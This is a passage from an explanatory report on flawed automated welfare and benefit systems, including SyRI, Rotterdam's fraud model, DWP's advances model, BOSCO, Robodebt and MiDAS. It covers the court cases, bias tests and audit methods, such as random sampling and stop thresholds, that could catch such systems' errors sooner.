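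The plaintiffs wanted TennCare to restore and maintain coverage for every class member who still lacked it until the agency had lawfully reassessed them. They did not ask for damages. In 2024 the judge ruled only on liability, having put off the question of whether the state could afford an injunction. The Network for Public Health Law describes the remedy as the next stage of the case.

Medicaid recipients in Florida brought a similar class action in 2023, *Chianne D.*, arguing that the state's termination notices did not properly explain why their coverage was ending.

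### Work requirements from January 2027

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 gives states another condition to check. By January 2027, they must generally require adults aged 19 to 64 covered by the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion to complete 80 hours a month of work, community service or certain other activities, unless exempt. A person can also qualify with a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

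The Act requires states to use reliable data they already have, such as payroll records, before asking people for proof. If a state cannot confirm that someone complies, it must notify her, give her 30 days to respond, and continue her coverage during that time. It must also check whether she qualifies on another basis before ending her coverage.

Automated checks should work best for employees with steady wages. Payroll records may not show hours, and they will not show volunteering or unpaid care. Medical claims may show a diagnosis but not whether the illness is serious enough for an exemption. People whose circumstances are not fully captured in these records will depend more on a clear notice and on staff who can assess other evidence.

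Even steady wages can cause trouble if the software counts them by payment date. Suppose a cleaner earns $600 a month, due on the first. August 1, 2027, is a Sunday, so her employer pays her on Friday, July 30. The payroll data then show $1,200 for July and nothing for August, although she worked the same hours in both months.

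## Access to hidden systems: SyRI, fraud scores and BOSCO

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) to combine government records and find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. It usually didn't tell people that they had been flagged, whereas TennCare did notify people, in misleading letters, that their coverage was ending. SyRI was separate from the risk model in the childcare scandal, although both ranked people by suspicion.

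### How SyRI produced a risk report

The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city council and the tax authority, asked the minister for social affairs to run a project.
2. A foundation that handles data for municipalities combined their records and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
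3. Software checked the coded records against a risk model. Each indicator a person met added points, and rarer indicators added more.
4. If the total reached a preset cut-off, the foundation restored the person's name and sent the data to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided whether she deserved investigation.
5. If they thought so, the minister sent the participating bodies a risk report and kept it in a register for up to two years.

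The law allowed SyRI to use 17 categories of data, including work, tax, housing, debts, education, pensions and health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any personal data that it could not use.

The government published only a few examples of indicators. One was that a person had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registered several vehicles within a short time. A man who had just inherited his father's garages and the cars inside them would fit that description.

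The government had no legal duty to tell him about the report. It announced each project in the official gazette, and he could ask to see his entry in the register, but he would first have needed a reason to suspect he was in it.

### What the Hague court decided without seeing the model

Several civil rights groups sued to stop SyRI, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. They argued that it used deep learning, a form of machine learning, to sort citizens into risk profiles. The state replied that SyRI merely compared existing facts using "a simple decision tree".

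The court could not tell which side was right because the state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators and had given the judges no other information they could verify. The state argued that disclosure would lead people to change their behaviour to avoid detection. For the purposes of the case, the judges accepted that SyRI was not using deep learning at the time, but they noted that the law would have allowed it.

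Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a government to interfere with private life only if the interference is lawful, necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to that aim. On February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation failed this test because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". Nobody outside the government could check whether the indicators pointed to fraud, or whether the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as suspicious. The second concern was serious because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The analysts' review did not satisfy the court, since their method was also secret. The court could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it.

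The state therefore lost the case because of its secrecy. The claimants did not have to show that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone, which would have been nearly impossible. But they won without learning how the model worked. They had asked for the risk models from two projects, and the court refused to order disclosure, partly because they could seek it through a separate administrative procedure.

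The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. It left open whether a risk report counted as an automated decision under EU data protection law, although it held that a report significantly affected a person's private life. It did not rule on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy. It accepted that fighting fraud justified linking records and that agencies could lawfully use risk profiles. It suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for keeping a model secret.

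The government could therefore try again with a different law. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that the government proposed a broader law, which critics called "Super-SyRI", that would let public bodies and private parties share and analyse even more data.

### What access revealed in Rotterdam, Sweden and Amsterdam

Journalists learned far more about a machine-learning fraud model in Rotterdam, because the city gave it to them in response to freedom of information requests. Rotterdam used the model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that requested the model, published its analysis with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

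The model used 315 variables, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and caseworkers' opinions of a person. The city had trained the model on data about 12,707 people it had previously investigated. They were not a random sample of recipients, so the model could have learned the habits of earlier investigators as well as real signs of error.

The journalists tested the model by changing one characteristic of an invented recipient and recalculating the score. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. A claimant who knew only her own score could not have discovered this, because she would also have needed to know the score she would have had as a man.

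The city had already suspended the model in 2021, after its own audit office warned of biased results. It told the journalists that it could not guarantee a model free of bias, which was easier to admit because it no longer used the model.

Sweden's social insurance agency refused to disclose its model, so Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet studied the model's results. They obtained data from the agency's inspectorate on 6,129 people the agency had investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents who stay home with a sick child. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had selected the other 1,047 at random.

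The random group made the test possible. Suppose 10% of randomly chosen men and 10% of randomly chosen women have made errors, but the model selects women twice as often as men. Error rates cannot then explain why it selects more women. In their 2024 investigation, the journalists found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree. It also wrongly flagged members of these groups more often. The agency replied that its system complied with Swedish law and that revealing how it worked would help people evade checks.

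Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed a closer look. It used 15 characteristics, such as a person's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. The designers chose a type of model that shows how much each characteristic adds to a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, consulted outside experts and tested it for bias.

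The first version still wrongly flagged migrants more often, even though it left out nationality, because other facts about a person can be correlated with nationality. The designers then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until the groups' results on the old data were closer together.

In 2023 the city tried Smart Check for three months on about 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it that November after spending about €500,000. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published the history in 2025, after the city had opened its files to them.

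The pilot casts doubt on any fairness test that an agency runs only once, before launch. But it went roughly as a pilot should, because Amsterdam checked the results on real applicants and stopped before expanding the system. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates had opposed Smart Check from early on, arguing that the city should not treat people asking for help as suspects, and making the model fairer would not have resolved that objection.

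### Britain's model for benefit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit usually need money before their first payment arrives, and DWP will lend them up to the amount of that payment. Since 2021 a machine-learning model has scored requests for these advances. An employee reviews each request scored as high risk and decides whether to pay it.

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had to use a freedom of information request to obtain DWP's internal analysis of the model's fairness. The analysis, written in February 2024, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. DWP itself published a later analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers April 2024 to March 2025 and gives two ratios for each group. The first compares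 how often the model referred the group's requests to an employee, and the second compares how often the employee then refused to pay.

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Refused after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 or over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
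| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 is less alarming than it looks, because people over 65 made only 0.1% of the requests. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is harder to excuse. Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and employees refuse half of those referred. The other 50 people get their money after an unnecessary check. For every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, the model would refer 280 and employees would refuse 81, so 199 people would go through an unnecessary check, about four times as many.

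Referrals of foreign nationals were about as likely to end in refusal as referrals of British applicants, so the model's warnings were about equally reliable for both groups. But if the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and employees again refuse half, 50 British applicants are checked unnecessarily, compared with 117 foreign applicants.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It pointed out that an employee always makes the decision and that people whose requests were approved after a referral typically waited only one extra day. A one-day delay is a small harm compared with those in the Dutch childcare scandal. But the analysis counts every refusal as a correct referral, so it cannot show how many honest people the employees refused.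 It also could not test for bias by race or sex, because too few of the people referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions.

DWP also says the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random control group. It describes that group as a mix of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the mix would have at least half the fraud rate of the high-risk group. DWP probably sampled the same percentage of each, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the published description.

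In a letter to members of parliament, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refusals. He credited DWP's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department did not say whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model.

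### Does disclosure help fraudsters?

The Dutch state, the Swedish agency and DWP all defended secrecy by arguing that fraudsters could use the information. In its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withholds the model's architecture, its training data and how often it is used, citing an exemption for information that could hamper crime prevention. DWP withholds even the model's name and version. Trendall counted 17 redacted fields.

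The objection has some force. If a fraudster learns that a newly opened bank account adds points, he can use an old one. An honest claimant has less reason to switch accounts, so publishing the indicator could make the model worse at telling the two apart.

But this applies mainly to indicators that people can easily change or fake, and to the exact score that triggers a check. People cannot change their age to avoid suspicion. A fraudster would probably not benefit from knowing how many records DWP used to train its model, or how often the model refers people of different ages. An agency could publish this information and keep the most exploitable indicators secret.

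An independent reviewer should also be able to check whether each redaction is justified. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that people refused information under the Freedom of Information Act can complain and have the refusal reviewed, but can't do the same for information left out of a transparency record. She warned that departments might be "marking their own homework".

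Another option is confidential inspection, which fits the Hague court's suggestion that other safeguards might compensate for secrecy. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, did this when it visited DWP and saw classified information about the advances model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality, "or similar", is not a risk factor in the model. The IMA was satisfied with the safeguards and closed the case in August 2026.

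This is better than no outside check, but it offers limited reassurance. Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version still treated migrants worse. Whatever the IMA saw, it could not publish an explanation of why DWP's model referred foreign nationals more than twice as often. Others have to trust its conclusion, and a person referred by the model cannot use the inspection to argue her own case.

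### Why selection is harder to contest than a refusal

When DWP refuses a claimant an advance, she knows it has made a decision, and she can appeal and offer evidence that she qualifies. According to DWP's transparency record, people can appeal payment decisions in the usual way, but there is "no distinct process for the model".

A claimant selected for a check has much less information to work with. She may not know that a model chose her, and neither does the employee reviewing her request. DWP withholds this information from its staff and mixes in low-risk requests so that a high score will not prejudice them. This sensibly guards against the deference that Dutch officials might have shown to a high score, but it also means that the one person she can speak to cannot tell her why DWP picked her.

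Bank statements can prove that her claim is correct, but not that the model was wrong to select her, since a model can reasonably flag some honest people. Proving unfair selection requires data on many people, including those the model did not select. If the check clears her, she has no refusal to appeal against, even if she waited weeks for her money.

In *Risky business*, Stevens describes claimants whose benefits DWP suspended for months after flagging them as a high fraud risk. One member of parliament said 29 of her constituents had contacted her about suspended payments. For claimants without savings, months without money can do as much damage as a refusal, but they may still be waiting for a decision they can appeal.

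The way DWP selects claims for review will soon affect many more people, because it is expanding Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had gone through a review for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, and expect that millions more will go through one. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) reports that 20% of reviewed claims were incorrect in 2024–25. The other 80% were correct, so a better method of selection could spare many people a review.

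IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on November 19 that DWP is now testing an AI model to help identify claims for review. According to DWP, staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

In October, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no figures and replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". One model refers advances to staff and another is about to select claims for review, but the minister's statement can still be true if DWP does not count either check as a fraud investigation. To a claimant who has to produce months of bank statements,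 such a check may seem no different from a fraud investigation.

### How Civio found BOSCO's errors without the code

Spain's BOSCO applies coded eligibility rules, not predictions, to decide who gets the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. According to the free-software campaign group FSFE (2026), everyone who already had the discount had to register again under stricter rules by the end of 2018, and BOSCO reassessed them. People apply through their electricity company, which enters their details. BOSCO checks these against government records and returns a yes or a no.

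Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for government transparency, had built an online tool to help people work out whether they qualified. The tool used the published rules, so it could serve as a rough check on BOSCO. People began to report that the electricity company had turned them down even though they were eligible according to Civio's tool. Civio then obtained technical documents and test results from the government and concluded that BOSCO was wrongly refusing some people on widows' pensions and some large families.

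Such a fault can arise when a system checks a fact that doesn't affect entitlement. Large families qualified whatever their income, but BOSCO could refuse them if it had no permission to look up what they earned.

Refused applicants could not easily see this because they were told little about why they had been refused. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reports that only 1.1 million of a possible 5.5 million beneficiaries were getting the discount, although the government had expected 2.5 million. Those figures do not show how many people BOSCO wrongly refused. Civio also blamed the complicated application process, which would have put off some people before the software assessed them.

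Civio's method worked because the eligibility rules were public and anyone could apply them to a household. It would not work for a fraud score, because no published rule sets the score a person should get. Even for BOSCO, the method could find only errors that showed up in complaints or documents, so Civio asked for the source code to look for others.

### The Spanish Supreme Court's order

The government refused to release the code, and Spain's transparency council declined to order its release. Civio went to court and lost twice. The government argued that the code was protected by copyright and that publishing it would endanger security, because attackers could search it for weaknesses and reach the personal data BOSCO handles. The Supreme Court agreed in November 2024 to hear the case, as Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) recounts.

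On September 11, 2025, Spain's Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) ordered the government to give Civio the code. The judgment, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), treats copyright and security as interests to weigh against the public's right to information, not as automatic reasons to refuse. According to the court's summary, it also described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the authorities.

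The copyright objection was weak because the state owned the program and used it to carry out a public duty. Reading the code would not allow Civio to sell it. Idaho's trade-secret claim for its budget formula had the same weakness.

Security was a more serious concern, since published code can help attackers find flaws, though it can also help others find them and get them repaired. The court did not accept that a general risk justified withholding everything. An agency can publish the rules that decide who gets a benefit while keeping passwords and personal records secret. The argument that disclosure helps fraudsters is weaker for these rules than for a risk score, because the law already sets out what people must do to qualify.

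The ruling concerned one program, and other agencies may still resist. In *Hidden automated decisions for social services*, Vink (2026) reported in August that Civio was preparing new requests that would cite the judgment. Algorithms used in social security and public employment services were among its first targets.

Source code would reveal less about some of those systems than about BOSCO. In a program with written rules, a reader can compare each condition with the law and find the one that wrongly requires a large family's income. The code of a machine-learned system may show only how the software trains a model. To repeat the Rotterdam tests, Civio would need the trained model, and to repeat the Swedish ones, it would need records of whom the agency had selected and what it had found.

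BOSCO's code also would not show which applicants it had wrongly refused. To find them, the ministry would have to correct the program and rerun the old applications.

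## How the errors were found and what would have found them sooner

Amsterdam found Smart Check's faults in a three-month trial because the city checked the model's results itself. Elsewhere, lawyers, including some who worked for the government, usually spotted the fault, but the agency carried on for months or years afterwards. The delays in the table are counted from the earliest warning with a known date.

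| System | Fault began | First dated warning | Who found the fault | Stopped | Delay | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, legal advice | The government's own lawyers | November 2019 | About 5 years | 433,000 |
| Dutch childcare benefit | Before 2013 | March 2017, internal legal advice | A parents' lawyer, an official, the Ombudsman | October 2019 | 2 years 7 months | 43,753 recognised by the end of 2025 |
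| Idaho care budgets | July 2011 | January 2012, lawsuit | Participants and their lawyers | 2014, for everyone | 2–3 years | About 3,600 in the program |
| Universal Credit, two wages in one month | 2013 | 2018, court challenge | Claimants and their lawyers | November 2020 | At least 1 year 10 months | Perhaps 85,000 |
| Arkansas care hours | January 2016 | January 2017, state lawsuit | Legal aid lawyers | May 2018 | 16 months | About 8,800 in the program |
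| Australian payment cancellations | April 2022 | September 2023, legal advice | Lawyers advising on something else | July 2024 | 10 months | 964 |
| MiDAS fraud findings | October 2013 | April 2015, lawsuit | Claimants and their lawyers | August 2015 | 4 months | 49,910 accused |

MiDAS employees had also warned the agency's director, but the date is unknown, so the four-month delay for MiDAS is a minimum. If Services Australia's April 2021 question about the word "must" counts as a warning, the delay over the cancellations grows to more than three years. The table omits TennCare because its faults ended at different times, and SyRI because no outsider saw enough to identify an error. It also omits systems whose faults nobody has found, so the typical delay is probably longer than the table shows.

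Nobody noticed for 17 months that the Australian cancellations were unlawful, and MiDAS ran for 18 months before claimants sued. Regular checks could have shortened both periods. They would have helped less with Robodebt, because officials knew of the legal problem before the launch.

Lawsuits can force an agency to act, but they are slow. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) quotes Richard Eppink, a lawyer in the Idaho case, who told US senators that decades-long class actions by poor families are "not a viable plan for AI governance". The paper calls for continual monitoring of performance instead.

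### Why appeals are a weak alarm

Michigan's figures show how few errors can reach an appeal. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period, or 7.3%. Nobody appealed the other 62,784, of which the agency later reversed about 44,000.

Appeal rates vary greatly between benefits. Personal Independence Payment helps disabled people in Britain with extra costs, and claimants must ask DWP to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. JUSTICE reports that DWP left 780,000 awards unchanged at this stage between April 2013 and September 2020. Only 46% of those claimants went on to appeal, although 67% of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. These claimants had all challenged the decision once already, so they were probably more persistent than average.

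Some claimants may have given up because the first challenge seemed pointless. Disability Rights UK describes research in which claimants doubted that anyone had properly reconsidered their case, because the second letter was so similar to the first. In Australia, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, job seekers cannot appeal the demerits or the assessment that put them in the Penalty Zone.

Claimants often say nothing even when contacting the agency would bring them more money. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives DWP's estimate that people missed out on £3.7 billion in 2025–26 through their own errors, such as not reporting a change that would have raised their benefit. An agency therefore cannot assume that people who do not complain are getting the right amount.

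People who appeal also differ from those who do not. Someone with a lawyer, saved payslips and a debt of $20,000 is more likely to appeal than someone who owes $60 and has moved house twice. If the software makes most of its mistakes with people in the second group, appeals will miss those mistakes.

Even a successful appeal may reveal little about the method. DWP conceded 13% of the Personal Independence Payment appeals, about 47,000 cases, before a hearing, so no tribunal ruled on them. Government Technology reports that appeal judges in Michigan mentioned the data problem in many decisions, but each decision settled only one person's case.

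The results may also go unpublished, as Robodebt's tribunal decisions did. Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics* reports that people in Northern Ireland won 58.2% of oral hearings in 2025–26. The centre had to get the data through a freedom of information request and wants the government to publish such figures every year. DEWR could not even tell the Ombudsman how many provider decisions job seekers had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, because its records did not allow a reliable count.

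### How the same appeal results can hide different error rates

Let *e* be the error rate among all decisions, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and *b* the share of right decisions that people appeal. The wrong share of the appealed cases is then

ea / (ea + (1 − e)b).

Suppose two agencies each make 10,000 decisions, and the tribunal decides every appeal correctly.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
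|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *e* | 10% | 50% |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of wrong decisions appealed, *a* | 27% | 5.4% |
| Wrong decisions appealed | 270 | 270 |
| Right decisions | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of right decisions appealed, *b* | 2% | 3.6% |
| Right decisions appealed | 180 | 180 |
| Wrong share of appealed cases | 270 / 450 = 60% | 270 / 450 = 60% |
| Wrong decisions nobody appealed | 730 | 4,730 |

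Both agencies receive 450 appeals and lose 270 of them, although one makes five times as many errors as the other. The formula has three unknowns, but the appeal statistics provide only two facts, the number of appeals and the share that succeed. To find the error rate, someone has to look at decisions that nobody appealed.

Michigan eventually did this, which makes a rough estimate of all three unknowns possible. Judges upheld 8% of the computer's fraud findings on appeal, and the Associated Press adds that 64% ended in dismissal and 22% went back to the agency. If the 8% applies to all 4,955 appeals, and every finding that judges did not uphold was wrong, people appealed 4,559 wrong findings and 396 right ones. Adding the results of the agency's own review gives

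- *e* = 72%
- *a* = 9.4%
- *b* = 2.1%

On these assumptions, wrongly accused people were more than four times as likely to appeal as the others, but nine in ten of them still did not. The error rate was also higher among appealed cases, at 92%, than among all cases, at 72%. Elsewhere, appeals could just as easily understate the error rate. For example, a TennCare member who believed the notice's claim that the agency had considered every category had less reason to appeal than someone angry about a correct decision.

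A low reversal rate is weak evidence that a system works, but a high one is still a good reason to investigate, and Michigan's should have prompted an immediate inquiry.

### What a random sample of 200 cases would show

An agency could estimate its error rate directly by drawing 200 decisions at random from all those that went against claimants in a given month. An experienced official would decide each case again from the law and the evidence, without seeing the software's answer, and would contact the claimant if something was missing. If a share *p* of the sample turns out to be wrong, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about

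1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200).

| Wrong decisions in the sample | Estimated error rate | Margin, percentage points | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | ±4.2 | 6% to 14% |
| 100 | 50% | ±6.9 | 43% to 57% |
| 170 | 85% | ±4.9 | 80% to 90% |

The first two rows show what Agencies A and B could expect to find, and their ranges are far apart. The third row matches MiDAS's fully automated findings. With an error rate that high, even ten random cases would have been enough, since the chance that at least five would be wrong exceeds 99%. The margin of error barely changes with the total number of decisions, so a sample of 200 works about as well for a million decisions as for 10,000.

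Small samples usually miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a sample of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one example. The unlawful Australian cancellations averaged about 36 a month in a system that handled 640,000 cases a month, so a sample of all cases would almost certainly have missed them. In a sample of cancellations alone, every case would have been unlawful, but only a reviewer who read the amended Act would have noticed. Agencies therefore need to sample each kind of harmful decision separately and check it against the law.

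A sample used to check a risk score must also include people the model did not select. Without a random comparison group like Sweden's, an agency cannot tell whether the model finds errors or only flags the kinds of people who were already suspected.

### Existing audits and what they leave out

Agencies already run large random audits. For DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), specialists checked a sample of claims and found that 24 in 100 Universal Credit claims were overpaid or underpaid. The National Audit Office says this year's sampling covered benefits making up 91% of spending.

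The sampling excludes Universal Credit advances because DWP does not count them as part of the benefit. But the only machine-learning model the National Audit Office counted as deployed in October 2025 was the one that scores requests for advances. Britain's most thorough check on benefit payments therefore does not cover the decisions this model influences.

Audit results also depend on how the agency classifies errors. If a claimant misreports income from another DWP benefit, the department sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though its own files contain the correct figure. The auditor has objected to this since 2018–19 and thinks the department should record such cases as its own errors. Civil Service World's *DWP urged to target staff mistakes in fraud-and-error crackdown* reports that in February 2026 members of parliament complained that the department had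 published research into the causes of fraud and claimants' errors, but not into the causes of its own errors.

American Medicaid rules come closest to the sample described above. CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, explains that its main error measure does not cover all denials and terminations, so each state must separately review at least 200 Medicaid denials and terminations (CMS 2018). Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the reviewers must work separately from the staff who decide eligibility. Tennessee had the same duty while TennCare's software was overlooking whole categories of coverage, so a sampling rule does not guarantee that such errors will be found. Reviewers have to check every category, including those the software never considered.

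The American food aid program, SNAP, measures errors in both payments and refusals but treats the results very differently. The national payment error rate for 2025 was 10.62%, against a legal threshold of 6% (USDA, 2026). A state below the threshold avoids federal penalties, as Iowa HHS (2026) notes of its own result. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service also checks cases in which a state denied, ended or suspended food aid, and found a fault in 44.5% of them in 2023. This figure includes wrong procedures, unclear notices and delays, so many of the decisions themselves may have been right. In 2024 the rate was 18.4% in Idaho and 82.3% in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

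FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, objects that states face penalties for payment errors but get no reward for making sure that eligible people receive help. It blames this for steep falls in the number of recipients. States do have an incentive to refuse doubtful claims, because doing so can reduce their payment errors. But the falls alone cannot prove that this incentive caused them, since some people may no longer qualify. An audit should give a wrongful refusal at least as much weight as an overpayment.

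### Checks before launch and when the law changes

Before a system starts, the agency running it should publish the legal basis for each step that can reduce a payment or create a debt. Holmes, as quoted by the financial regulator APRA (2024), found it "remarkable how little interest there seems to have been" in whether Robodebt was legal. If publication had been required, the department would have had to name the provision that allowed it to divide a year's income by 26, and any welfare lawyer could have checked it. Publication also protects against a compliant legal opinion like the one the department obtained in 2017.

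The agency should then run the software on old cases that people have decided, without letting its results take effect. For Robodebt, 200 files with payslips would have been enough. Staff would have calculated the kitchen hand's debt as zero, while the computer would have calculated it as A$6,695. In Michigan, such a trial would have compared the computer's fraud findings with those of investigators who had interviewed the claimant. The human decisions must themselves be sound, which rules out those made by investigators who follow the same logic trees as the computer.

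A trial of this kind cannot expose a bad rule that both the clerk and the computer apply correctly, such as Universal Credit's double counting. Someone also has to ask whether the results make sense, for example when a woman's monthly award jumps from £63 to £950 although her job has not changed.

Agencies must repeat these checks whenever the law changes, even if nobody touches the software. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's audit committee received a list of new legislation twice a year, but the list did not prompt anyone to compare the amended law with the program. The Ombudsman recommended a short guide for staff drafting legislation, naming who must check that automated systems will comply. A stricter rule would suspend an automated step after an amendment until a lawyer and a programmer jointly confirmed that it matched the new text. Joint confirmation would have forced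 DEWR's lawyers and policy staff to compare their assumptions.

### Counting reversals and unanswered letters

Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported against people in the Penalty Zone. After speaking to the job seekers, it rejected 27% of the reports. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, 21% of the rejections from July 2022 onwards were for medical conditions, and another 21% were because the person had misunderstood the requirement. DEWR had this information, but the Ombudsman could not establish what DEWR did with it. The department first said it had an app to flag risks such as a sudden rise in a provider's demerits, then admitted the app was unfinished.

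Agencies should track reversals by the rule, office or software version that produced the decision. They should include cases they conceded before a hearing, because otherwise they can improve their record by conceding early. If 60% of appeals against decisions made under a rule succeed, the agency should audit a random sample of the other decisions made under it, for the reason Agencies A and B illustrate.

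Agencies should also count unanswered letters, since Robodebt and MiDAS both treated a missing reply as proof against the claimant. Suppose claimants usually answer 85% of an agency's letters but only 40% of those from a new system. Most likely, the letters are going to old addresses or people do not understand them. Until the agency knows which, it should not take money from anyone just for failing to reply.

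### When a system should stop

Britain's auditor has qualified DWP's accounts for 38 years in a row because of fraud and error in benefit spending. A qualification is a formal statement that part of the spending did not follow the law, but it does not oblige the department to stop anything. A stop threshold therefore has to state in advance what happens when the system crosses it.

Suppose an agency will tolerate an error rate of 5% among its debt notices. It would expect 10 wrong notices in a random sample of 200, but could find a few more by chance. If it stops the system whenever it finds 16 or more, it will needlessly stop a system with a true error rate of exactly 5% in about 4% of audits, or about once every two years if it audits monthly. It will stop a system with a true error rate of 10% in about 86% of audits, and one like MiDAS every time.

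The tolerable rate should depend on the harm. An agency might accept 5% for a letter asking about a small discrepancy, but probably not for a fraud finding that carries a fourfold penalty. Some faults should stop a system without any sampling. When a lawyer advises that a whole class of decisions is unlawful, as DEWR's lawyer did in draft advice in March 2024, one credible opinion is enough to justify a pause.

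The stop should apply to cuts, debts and penalties, and payments should continue. An agency also needs staff and a manual procedure ready before it launches the software. Otherwise, new applicants will have to wait if the software is stopped, as they did when a court banned the Arkansas formula.

Someone other than its owner should decide when a paused system can restart. DEWR's secretary has said that paused penalties will resume "once I am satisfied" that they will operate lawfully (People Matters, 2026). He may well judge correctly, but his department failed to notice the original error.

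### Access for outsiders

Robodebt's Ombudsman relied on officials for documents. To avoid this, an outside body needs direct access to the case files, legal advice and software, so that it can also draw its own sample. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) suggests giving researchers and civil society groups controlled access in secure settings, as statistical agencies already do with sensitive personal data. Such access would have made the Swedish and Rotterdam tests possible without years of information requests.

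Such audits remain rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that, despite much research on public-sector AI, there are comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use. Its audit of a public employment agency used five years of real decisions and followed disparities through each stage of recruitment. Internal oversight is also incomplete. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) describes a report that found the US tax agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

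*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* also proposes a sunset clause, which would require an evaluation after about three years, when the agency could abandon a disappointing system. Such an evaluation is useful for a system that slowly proves worthless, but it would come too late for a harmful one like MiDAS, which made its automatic fraud findings in less than two years.

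### Reopening past decisions

A random audit finds only a few of the people affected. If an agency made 10,000 decisions and 20 of the 200 sampled are wrong, about 980 more wrong decisions are still in force. *Corrective action under the MEQC program* (2017), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires American states to correct the errors in their Medicaid samples, identify the causes and propose a remedy for each. That work should be the start of a wider search for the other people affected.

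An agency that looks for errors may find many more than it expects. In March 2025, after DEWR had begun reviewing its penalty system, ACOSS reported newly disclosed failures affecting more than 10,000 people, over ten times as many as previously known.

Once an agency has identified a fault, it should find every decision the fault could have affected, including those that people lost on appeal or never challenged. It should suspend collection, decide the cases again and repay what it wrongly collected, without waiting for people to apply. This matters because many people never appeal, including most of those cleared by Michigan's review. TennCare instead left families to notice its mistakes.

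To do this, the agency must keep the data, the software version and the rule behind each decision. If the records cannot show what should have happened, as with the Australian cancellations, the agency should contact the people affected and bear the burden of proof, because its own fault created the gap. Claimants should have to supply evidence only for losses the agency cannot see, such as an eviction.

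### What the checks would cost

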